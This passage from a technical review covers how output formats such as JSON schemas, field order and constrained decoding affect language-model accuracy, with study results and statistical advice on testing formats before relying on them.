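| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 81.7 | 83.3 | 78.8 | 63.8 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, off | 100 | 100 | 96.3 | 93.3 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8, medium | 97.9 | 98.8 | 97.9 | 94.2 | – |

Moving the definitions from the schema to the system prompt clearly helped only GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 without reasoning, by 11 to 13 points. That is five or six of the 48 messages, although the results were stable over five runs. The system prompt is a reasonable default, since only Claude Haiku 4.5 did much better with an alternative, scoring 6 points higher with the user prompt.

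Contradictory definitions did more harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 7.1 per cent, well below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, which shows that it mostly followed the wrong definitions in the schema. GPT-5.5 labelled every message correctly when the definitions were consistent, wherever they were placed, but lost about a quarter of its accuracy when they conflicted.

Adding a reasoning field before the label raised scores by 15 to 24 points in every configuration where it was tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 17.5 points even at the medium reasoning setting, which suggests that a visible reasoning field can help even when a model can already reason before its response. The study tested the field only with definitions in the schema, so its effect with definitions in the system prompt is unknown.

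Conflicts are likely to arise when someone updates a definition in the prompt but not the copy in the schema. The model will probably then mislabel the items whose category changed, and a test set from before the update may contain few of them. Generating both copies from one source prevents this. Developers can test how much a model relies on the schema by running the same items with matching and then conflicting definitions. This took fewer than 100 calls per configuration in this experiment.

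### Records under the wrong parent

Extraction often ends with the model arranging records in a hierarchy. The model can copy every value correctly and still list a pupil, for example, under the wrong class. In *Right Values, Wrong Places*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this step alone by giving six open-weight models with 4 to 31 billion parameters lists of complete records and the rules for arranging them as nested JSON. A simple program could do this correctly.

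On lists of 48 shuffled records with five levels of grouping, Gemma 4 12B preserved 97.2 per cent of the values but put only 53.4 per cent in the right place. No model with 12 billion parameters or fewer got more than one of the 24 lists entirely right. The three models tested on lists of 16 records each got between 10 and 20 of the 24 entirely right. Larger models did better, but Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B each got only half of the lists with a deeper, narrower hierarchy entirely right.

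The models usually misplaced whole records. In the synthetic data, 98.6 per cent of the misplaced values that the researchers could trace had moved with the rest of their record. In an assignment error, the model puts a record under another valid parent, often one whose path differs from the correct path by a single identifier. In a hierarchy error, the model closes a container too early or too late, so a school may end up outside the list of schools.

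The researchers traced assignment errors to the shuffled input, which makes the model collect each group's members from all over the list as it writes, so they sorted the records into output order. For hierarchy errors, they replaced the nested output with separate entries, each labelled with its full path, so that the model had no containers to keep open. They predicted the effects of both changes before testing them on 48 new lists.

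| Lists entirely right, out of 48 | Shuffled, nested | Sorted, nested | Shuffled, full paths | Sorted, full paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0 | 47 | 0 | 48 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 3 | 10 | 13 | 48 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0 | 19 | 0 | 48 |

Sorting removed nearly all the assignment errors, which was enough for Qwen. Gemma and Ministral, however, placed more records outside the hierarchy after sorting. On real data about protein structures, sorting alone raised the three models' scores from 18, 22 and 7 lists out of 48 to 48, 48 and 45. Sorting also fixed every remaining failure of the two larger models on synthetic lists of up to 96 records.

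Constrained decoding helped only when it enforced more than valid JSON. On sorted input, a grammar that fixed the shape of the hierarchy made Ministral correct on every list. With the same grammar, Gemma tended to leave out an entire top-level group, but it stopped doing so when the grammar also fixed the number of groups.

Models are most likely to misplace records when the list is long and unsorted and identifiers recur under different parents, such as a Class 1 in several schools. Short test lists, schema validators and checks that every value is present will seldom reveal these errors. A better check compares each record's full path with its grouping fields in the source. When those fields are available, it is safer still to have the model write flat records and let ordinary code build the hierarchy. The experiments supplied the grouping fields, so they do not show how often models misplace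 records when they must first infer the groups from text.

### Valid orders with the wrong meaning

When a model turns a request into a transaction, a valid object may trigger a payment or a delivery. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) tested four open-weight models on 300 restaurant orders. The schema was either only written in the prompt or also enforced by the provider. An order counted as correct only if every detail matched, including sizes, changes to dishes and stated allergies. A response counted as unsafe if it accepted an order that the restaurant should refuse or query, for example because of an allergy or an unavailable item.

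| Model | Matches the schema, requested → enforced | Correct | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% → 100% | 83.0% → 81.3% | 0.3% → 0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% → 100% | 31.3% → 30.7% | 15.0% → 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7% → 100% | 31.7% → 36.0% | 13.3% → 8.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.7% → 100% | 0% → 2.0% | 45.0% → 41.7% |

Enforcement made every order valid but barely changed how many were correct. It did significantly reduce unsafe acceptances for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The test used older or smaller models, one prompt and a tiny menu, so the rates are weak evidence about a current commercial system.

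Even with the schema enforced, Qwen3 made mistakes that the schema could not rule out. A customer who wanted no dairy asked for cheese sauce on fries, and the model accepted the order. It also accepted pineapple on a burger, although the menu did not offer it. When a customer ordered two vegan bowls, "only one with avocado", the model put avocado in both.

Errors like these should be most common when a request conflicts with the menu or a dietary need, or when a change applies to only some of the items. The schema gives a wrong order the same format as a correct one, though it does not cause the misunderstanding. Listing the permitted extras in the schema would block pineapple, but it might lead the model to substitute another extra instead of asking the customer.

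Li recommends checking each order against the menu and safety rules, and refusing to execute it if any check fails. These checks would catch the pineapple. They would catch the cheese sauce only if the model had recorded the dairy restriction, so the software should also search the customer's own words for allergies. They would miss the two bowls with avocado, which break no menu rule. The surest way to catch that mistake is to read the order back to the customer before charging them.

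## Testing a format before relying on it

Few published experiments use the same model, schema and data as a developer's own project. Developers can test their own combination, as long as the test includes the inputs on which the format is likely to fail. The steps below are listed in the order in which to do them.

| Step | What it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down which inputs should be hard in this format, and the error expected on each | Weaknesses that follow from the format itself |
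| 2. Build a test group for each kind of hard input | Failures too rare to show up in random data |
| 3. Run the same items in two formats | Gains and losses that cancel out in the average |
| 4. Swap the order of the fields | Answers that come before the reasoning they need |
| 5. Request the format with and without enforcing it | Losses caused by the prompt, and those caused by the decoder |
| 6. Check the contents as well as the syntax | Valid outputs with wrong values |
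| 7. Repeat after any change of model, library or schema | Failures that an update introduces |

Testers should predict the hard inputs and the likely errors before they see the results, because almost any pattern of errors can be explained afterwards. For a plain-format sum, the hard inputs have columns whose digits add up to 9, and the expected error is a digit that is off by 1. The hard inputs for an answer-first JSON object are questions that need several dependent steps, and for nested records they are long, unsorted lists.

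### Why random tests miss blind spots

By the carry formula given earlier, a carry from the units column crosses at least four more columns in 4.5 of every 100,000 random sums. A test set of 10,000 random sums would contain 0.45 such sums on average, and nearly two thirds of test sets that size would contain none. Finding 100 of them would take about 2.2 million random sums. A model that got every one of these long-carry sums wrong but made no other mistakes would still score more than 99.99 per cent on random sums.

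It is easier to construct the hard sums. For six-digit numbers and a carry that crosses exactly m columns, with m from 0 to 4:

1. Choose units digits that add up to 10 or more.
2. In each of the next m columns, choose digits that add up to 9.
3. In the column after that, choose digits that do not add up to 9, and fill any remaining columns at random.
4. Make a partner for each sum by changing one units digit so that the units no longer carry.

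With m = 4, one such pair is 253,847 + 346,155 = 600,002 and 253,847 + 346,151 = 599,998. Changing one digit of the question changes every digit of the answer. The test needs the second sum in each pair because a model that always assumed a carry would get the first sum right every time.

A test with 200 pairs for each of the ten values of m has ten groups and 2,000 sums. If a model makes no errors in a group of 200, its true error rate on such sums is probably below 1.5 per cent (the 95 per cent upper limit). Each group needs its own score, because a model that failed only when a carry crossed four columns would get every sum in one group wrong and still score 90 per cent overall. To estimate accuracy in ordinary use, a developer can weight each group's score by how often its inputs occur.

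Zhao and colleagues balanced their training data for comparing numbers in a similar way. Two random four-digit numbers share their first three digits only about once in 900 pairs, so the researchers used five equally likely groups, in which at least the first 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 digits matched. The same design works for a test set.

### A worked comparison of two formats

Suppose a developer runs 500 questions in free text and in JSON, with these results:

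| | Right in JSON | Wrong in JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Right in free text | 360 | 40 |
| Wrong in free text | 20 | 80 |

Accuracy is 80 per cent in free text and 76 per cent in JSON, a loss of 4 points. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, shows whether chance could easily explain the loss. It ignores the 440 questions on which the formats agree. If b questions are right only in free text and c only in JSON, the statistic is:

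(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 20)² / 60 = 6.7

If neither format were better, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5 per cent of the time, so a value of 6.7 is good evidence of a real loss. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact version of the test that treats each disagreement as the toss of a fair coin. Under that assumption, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20, in either direction, has a probability of about 1.3 per cent.

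If the developer treated the two runs as independent samples, the probability would be about 13 per cent, and they might dismiss the loss as noise. The paired test is more sensitive because it removes the variation caused by differences in question difficulty. The 95 per cent interval for the loss is still wide, from about 1 to 7 points.

### Why changed answers tell more than averages

The same 4-point loss can arise in very different ways:

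| Right only in free text | Right only in JSON | Questions that changed | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2 | 24 | 16.7 |
| 40 | 20 | 60 | 6.7 |
| 90 | 70 | 160 | 2.5 |

In the top row, almost all the questions whose results changed under JSON went from right to wrong, and those 22 lost questions may share a feature that points to the cause. In the bottom row, the evidence for a net loss is weak, but nearly a third of the questions changed between right and wrong. Users would notice those changes even if average accuracy stayed the same.

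*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) called such changes "flips". It studied compressed models, whose average accuracy often stayed within 2 per cent of the original's while at least 5 per cent of answers changed. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The typical share of flips was about five times the typical difference in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical scores, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. These studies compared models rather than formats, but gains and losses cancel out in the same way when the format changes.

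Some of a model's answers can change between runs even when the format stays the same. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same Llama 3.1 8B model twice with the same settings, 1.3 per cent of its scores flipped. Changing the software, the number of GPUs or the type of GPU flipped 2.4 to 2.8 per cent. Random sampling adds more noise. A developer should therefore run one format twice and count the flips before comparing it with another. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) measures this baseline noise by rerunning an unchanged model with different batch sizes and row orders.

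The direction of the flips matters as well as their number. Two compressed versions of the Llama model had flip rates of 8.7 and 9.0 per cent. The first lost no accuracy overall, while the second lost 0.8 points, a highly significant drop.

If a format harms only one test group, pooling the groups can hide the damage. Kübler and colleagues propose finding the group with the most lopsided flips, after adjusting for group size. They then use simulation to check how lopsided the worst group would be by chance. In their simulations, this was the most sensitive test when only one group got worse.

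A test that finds no significant loss does not prove that two formats are equally good. To show that they are, a developer has to choose in advance the largest difference m that would be acceptable. Singh calculates the number of items needed from the share of items p that flip:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p / m²

This gives an 80 per cent chance of success if the true difference is zero. In the worked example p is 60/500, or 12 per cent, so showing equivalence to within 2 points would take 1,855 questions. With 500 questions, the smallest margin that could be shown with the same chance of success is about 3.9 points.

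### Changing one thing at a time

The field-order test should change only the order. The templates of Yu and colleagues nearly do this, but their answer-first version also has stricter layout instructions, such as a ban on any text before the heading "Answer:". A cleaner test would keep the same wording and swap two lines. The developer should also check the raw outputs, since some APIs have changed the field order without warning.

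A developer can copy the design of *The Format Tax* and run the same items in free text, with the format requested, and with the same request plus a mask that enforces the format. Comparing the results separates the effect of the request from the effect of the mask. Which does more harm depends on the model, so *Inference for Reasoning Models* advises testing the model that will be used.

The mask can also change the reasoning. To rule this out, Nguyen and colleagues saved each model's free-text reasoning and had a second model extract the answer from it, with and without constraints. On the Last Letter task, constraints raised accuracy for all six models in this comparison, for example from 69.4 to 72.4 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Part of the gain may come from the four-letter rule described earlier.

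Testing each requirement in a prompt separately can miss harm that arises only when they are combined. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) therefore tests all 27 combinations of its format, persona and urgency settings on the same 164 programming problems. It also reports the odds ratio b/c, which would be 2 in the worked example.

### Scoring errors that look like format effects

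A parser that misses correct answers in one format makes that format look worse than it is. Singh changed only the rule for extracting answers from one model's GSM8K responses, and measured accuracy rose from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* reports that many models rose by 200 places or more when Hugging Face replaced the answer checker on its ranking of open models.

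The effect can differ greatly between formats. The table shows how often the original rule-based scorer for MATH-500 in *The Format Tax* rejected an answer that its replacement, a language model judge, accepted.

| Format | Rejected by the rules, accepted by the judge |
|---|---|
| Free text | 3.3% |
| JSON | 4.4% |
| XML | 4.9% |
| LaTeX | 5.8% |
| Markdown | 10.5% |

The rules would have made Markdown look about 7 points worse than free text even if the model had solved the same problems in both. They rejected "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" because the reference answer was "3,5,7", and "10%" because the reference answer was "10". In about 0.1 per cent of cases, the judge rejected an answer that the rules accepted.

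Swapping the order of the fields can cause similar errors. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* reports that answers were harder to extract when untuned models gave the explanation first. Token limits can also cause such errors. *Inference for Reasoning Models* describes a Qwen model that scored an implausibly low 27.2 per cent because its reasoning was cut off.

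Each output should have a strict score for whether the real software would accept it and a lenient score for whether the answer is right. If only the strict score falls, a better parser or constrained decoding may fix the problem. If both fall, the model is probably answering worse. People should read a sample of the outputs where the two scores disagree, since the lenient score can be wrong.

### Checking the meaning of valid outputs

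In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), nearly all models could produce valid JSON, but the best one filled in only 83.0 per cent of values correctly from text, 67.2 per cent from images and 23.7 per cent from audio.

Even running a model's output may not reveal an error in it. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) covers tasks in which a model translates a problem into formal logic, constraints or a planning language. Of 1,495 wrong outputs, 1,230 ran without an error message, including all 187 in the planning language.

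*Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) recommends reporting validity and correctness separately and spending more effort on riskier tasks. Its automatic checks flagged many more problems in data extraction and compliance questions than in summaries. For extraction, a useful check compares every value with the source and looks for missing records. For transactions, it is also useful to check against business rules, as Li recommends.

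### How sensitive models are to format

A common measure of sensitivity is the spread, the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy across formats. Sclar, Choi and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, a tool for estimating it, in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023). They varied the layout of the prompt, such as separators, capitalization and numbering, rather than the format of the output. Across ten random formats, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. For GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum 56.

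Changing the format could also reverse the ranking of two models. In comparisons of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, when one model won by at least 2 points in one format, the other won by at least 2 points in a different format 14 per cent of the time.

In the later paper *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of this sensitivity to scoring. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's scores ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across templates when they compared the probabilities it gave to the answer options. When it wrote out its answers and a language model judged them, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. They report a range of 17 points under the judge, but twelve scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can differ by little more than 2 points, so the figure is probably a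 misprint for 1.7.

Average accuracy can stay stable across templates even when the results on individual questions change. When people checked a sample of the answers, only 73 per cent of questions had the same result, right or wrong, with all 12 templates. The figure was 86 per cent for ARC-Challenge and 52 per cent for the harder questions of GPQA.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models from 2024 on questions from seven tests, using five output formats. The average spread in scores across formats was 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B, 22.1 for Mistral-7B, 55.4 for Gemma-2-9B and 76.3 for Phi-4. Much of the spread came from outputs that the scorer could not parse. In the JSON format, Phi-4 began 85.3 per cent of its outputs with a Markdown code fence and scored 0.7 per cent. Mehta also limited outputs to 24 tokens, which probably cut off many answers in the format that asked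 for reasoning first.

The results in *The Format Tax* allow a similar calculation for newer models. The next table gives the spread, in points, across free text, JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The format was requested but not enforced, and hidden reasoning was switched off.

| Model | GPQA | MATH-500 | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.1 | 5.6 | 11.9 |
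| GPT-5.4 nano | 5.6 | 2.7 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.4 | 4.0 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.4 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.6 | 9.1 | 16.8 |

These spreads are much smaller than Mehta's largest, partly because the scoring was more forgiving. A large spread does not always mean that structure did harm, since Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did worst in free text on ZebraLogic. GPQA has only 198 questions, so differences of a few points there may be due to chance. The table does not cover the strongest models of late 2026.

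The wording around a format can matter too. In one set of runs by Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77 per cent on Last Letter when it answered in JSON with a reasoning field, but the standard deviation across three wordings of the task was 27 points. One prompt per format is therefore too few for a reliable test. The spread in scores across formats is also hard to compare between studies, because it tends to grow as researchers try more formats.

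### When to test again

A format that tested well can fail after a change to any part of the system. In the enforced XML test mentioned earlier, the newer GPT-5.4 nano did far worse than GPT-5 nano. In tests by Kübler and colleagues, a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.7 per cent, compared with 57.2 per cent for the original. The drop was much smaller with a different software library, so they suspect a bug in the first one.

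Changes to a schema also need testing. Fan attributes GPT-4o-mini's low accuracy with a long schema to redundant required fields, which a developer might add without expecting them to affect the answers.

Repeating the test takes less computation if the developer has saved every output and its score, because only the new version has to run. Kübler and colleagues also shortened one large test by running the original model ten times with some randomness and dropping the questions whose score never changed. The remaining questions accounted for 2,116 of the 2,472 flips caused by one form of compression. For a format test, inputs predicted to be hard should stay in the set even if the current model always gets them right, since an updated model could get them wrong.

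### What a passed test leaves open

A perfect score does not show which algorithm a model uses. A model that looks five columns ahead and one that resolves carry chains of any length would both pass every group in the addition test above. Only a longer chain would distinguish them. A model could also use different methods for different kinds of input.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found evidence of this in three models. They traced circuits for variants of the same task that differed in wording, complexity or subject, then tested each circuit on another variant. Both circuits worked on both variants in 43 of 136 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. For addition, which they traced only in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both circuits worked in three of five pairs. Passing a test with one style of question is therefore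 limited evidence that a model will pass with another.

Test groups based on predicted failures also miss the failures nobody predicted. A developer can find some of these by adding a random sample of real requests, reading the answers that changed between formats, and making a new test group for any new kind of error. The sample will still miss some rare failures. If 3,000 randomly sampled requests produce no errors, the true error rate is probably below 0.1 per cent, which could still mean up to 1,000 wrong answers a day in a system that handles a million requests a day.
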